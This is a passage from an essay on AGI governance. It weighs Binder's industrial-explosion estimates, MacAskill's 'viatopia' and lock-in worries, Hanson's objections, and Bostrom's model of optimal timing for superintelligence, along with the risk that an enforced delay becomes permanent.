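Countries that build more factories today soon run short of workers to staff them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its workers as well. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it made. Growth would be slower at first. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time.

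People could demolish most of what such an economy built, but they might not be able to restore the balance of power. A two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production, which it could use to make weapons. A government that no longer needed its people as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them, and citizens who later wanted a different kind of society might then be unable to get it. Burning fossil fuels to power the expansion would damage the climate, and Binder calculates that avoiding them would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

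The loss from waiting depends on who waits. If every country delays by a year, each gets every later gain a year late, including cheap housing and medical equipment. If only one delays, it has half its rivals' capacity for as long as they all keep doubling. Governments can therefore end up growing fast to keep up with their rivals, even if they would all prefer slower growth. Binder expects the profits to be so large that "someone would say yes".

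MacAskill is somewhat more hopeful about an agreement. New power stations are hard to hide, so countries could limit how many they build each year and respond if somebody cheats. But they would have to detect cheating quickly. If one country's output stays flat while another's secretly doubles every year, the second country is 41% ahead after six months and 300% ahead after two years. Friedman also objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that monitoring can show that a state has broken an agreement but can't give states a reason to stay in one after technology or relative power has changed.

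Current production is far from Binder's scenario. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of precision gearboxes currently caps humanoid robot production at about 500,000 a year, around 30 times what manufacturers make now. Governments that want limits therefore have some time to write them, though probably not much if AGI arrives soon.

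### Viatopia

Someone who doesn't know which end is best could aim for a good position from which to choose. A teenager with no career in mind, for example, can still tell that an education will help. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill calls such a position for society *viatopia*. He defines it as a stage at which society is heading towards a future nearly as good as possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future.

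MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose the final society now, and later generations have usually found their choices appalling. The second approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, good ways of debating values, and a wide variety of futures still possible. One version is the *long reflection*, a safe and stable period in which people work out what the best society would be.

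The town's lease keeps all five ends open, but it doesn't make the council richer or wiser. Viatopia would require wealth and wisdom too, so a high robustness ratio isn't enough. Some of its features also conflict. The technology that brings abundance makes permanent control possible, and MacAskill wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is a kind of lock-in. MacAskill calls his list of features provisional, and it doesn't yet specify how much abundance would be worth giving up to keep another future possible.

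### Would lock-in really last?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal rulers or machines would keep their values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that nations, cities and firms can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still decays as people modify it and the systems around it change. Immortal beings could also keep competing with one another. Hanson therefore thinks permanent control would require one power to keep its values stable and take over the world. The only route to this that MacAskill's book offered was an AI that improved itself extremely quickly, which Hanson thinks unlikely. Even such a power would probably meet competition from aliens in about a billion years.

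MacAskill's 2025 essay gives a partial answer. Checking working systems against a stored original is meant to prevent the drift that Hanson describes, and treaties or easily defended star systems could make a division of power permanent without a single ruler. But no one has tested the checking method for even a decade, and it works only if whoever runs it continues to want the original values.

Hanson's objection is strongest against claims about millions of years. It matters less to people deciding whether to take a step now, because even a regime that lasted only 300 years would be irreversible for anyone living under it.

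### The lives lost to delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, x, is below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40.

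This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and waiting could make it safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. With Bostrom's figures of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, the formula gives these delays:

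| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and often also when it improves very slowly, because waiting gains little.

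Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after an AGI-capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. More detailed versions of the model therefore often favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years to learn from it. In one version, developers also run safety tests and use the results to decide how long to wait.

The death rate in Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With the real death rate, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The delay would be somewhat shorter if the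 model included the aging of today's population. Correcting the death rate changes the delay less if safety improves faster.

The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom showed in 2003 that someone who gives equal weight to future generations could accept very long delays for a small gain in safety. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he does not endorse the narrower view all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

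The argument from lives lost applies unequally to the three decisions. It is a strong reason not to delay medical uses of superintelligence without good cause. But once people have the resulting medicines, hardly anyone will die because a claim to a distant star has to wait another 50 years. Slowing industry falls in between, since industry supplies the buildings and equipment that hospitals and laboratories need.

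### Can people enforce a delay without making it permanent?

If rivals have an interest in breaking a delay, someone must enforce it, and the enforcer might never give up its power. Hanson warns that any authority strong enough to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between countries, could itself lock in the world's values. MacAskill's book had recognised part of this problem when it described a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that MacAskill overlooked the danger from the regulators.

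Bostrom describes other ways for a pause to become permanent. The campaign for it could make the idea of superintelligence unacceptable, or enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian government. A pause could also last indefinitely without anyone choosing that. If healthy middle-aged people always control the decision, each generation may prefer, for the same reasons, to wait a few more decades.

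This risk has the same effect as the chance that a storm destroys the town's shore during the lease. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and acting now has a 30% chance of ruining it, so acting is worth 70. Waiting would cut that chance to 10% and be worth 90, but with probability q the delay never ends and the good future never comes. Waiting is then worth 90 × (1 − q), which is more than 70 only if q is below about 22%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a delay can be a mistake even if it makes the decision itself much safer.

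The size of q depends on how people enforce the delay. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading AI developer to use its lead for safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such leads currently last only a few months. Two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the data centres were idle. A worldwide ban with no end date could last longest, but it would need the strongest enforcer and leave nowhere for development to continue. The delays that are easiest to end are therefore often too short or too weak to stop a determined rival.

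Ending a delay also doesn't return the world to where it was. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance dangerously fast when it ends. A commenter in the forum discussion of *AI 2040* suggests reducing chip production during a long freeze, so that any restart would be slow. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040* as meant to keep the whole process reversible. But another commenter points out that its policy of total research transparency can't be reversed, since nobody can make published research secret again.

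An approver should therefore treat the enforcement system as a first step itself and review it before anyone builds it. The review would need to establish who can end the delay, whether the enforcer could prevent them, and what happens if nobody acts. A delay that lapses unless many governments renew it is less likely to become permanent, but easier for one impatient government to end.

### Where the calculation breaks down

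The town could estimate the value of waiting because its residents agreed on five acceptable ends. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, a law journal article, describes competing visions for space, including extracting resources for people on Earth, settling other planets, and preservation. Some supporters of one vision regard another as a disaster, so they wouldn't agree to put it on a list of acceptable ends. A robustness ratio would then depend mostly on who wrote the list.

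People don't agree on the probabilities either. With the invented numbers above, someone who gave an enforcer a 10% chance of keeping its power would wait, while someone who gave it a 40% chance would act. MacAskill and Hanson could easily differ by that much, and there are no past cases to show which of them is right. The town had a similar difficulty with its shipping line, but most of the town's figures could change a good deal without changing the decision.

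We also don't know who will choose later. Kreps's formula assumes that the first step doesn't change what a later chooser wants. After AGI, the first step might change that completely. MacAskill expects that most new beings will probably be AI systems with designed preferences. If the first government to build them designs them to love its constitution, they will be delighted with it, but beings that a rival government designed to love a different constitution would be delighted with that one. People might also keep their own beliefs from changing, for example by asking an AI assistant to keep them faithful to a religion.

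One response is to leave the hardest questions to a superintelligence that people trust. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the coming challenges, but that others will arrive first. For example, people would have to negotiate agreements to share power beforehand, because a country that already has superintelligence may see no reason to sign one. In doing so, they would partly decide who makes the later choices. They can't use an option-value calculation to make that decision, because the calculation depends on whose later choices they count.
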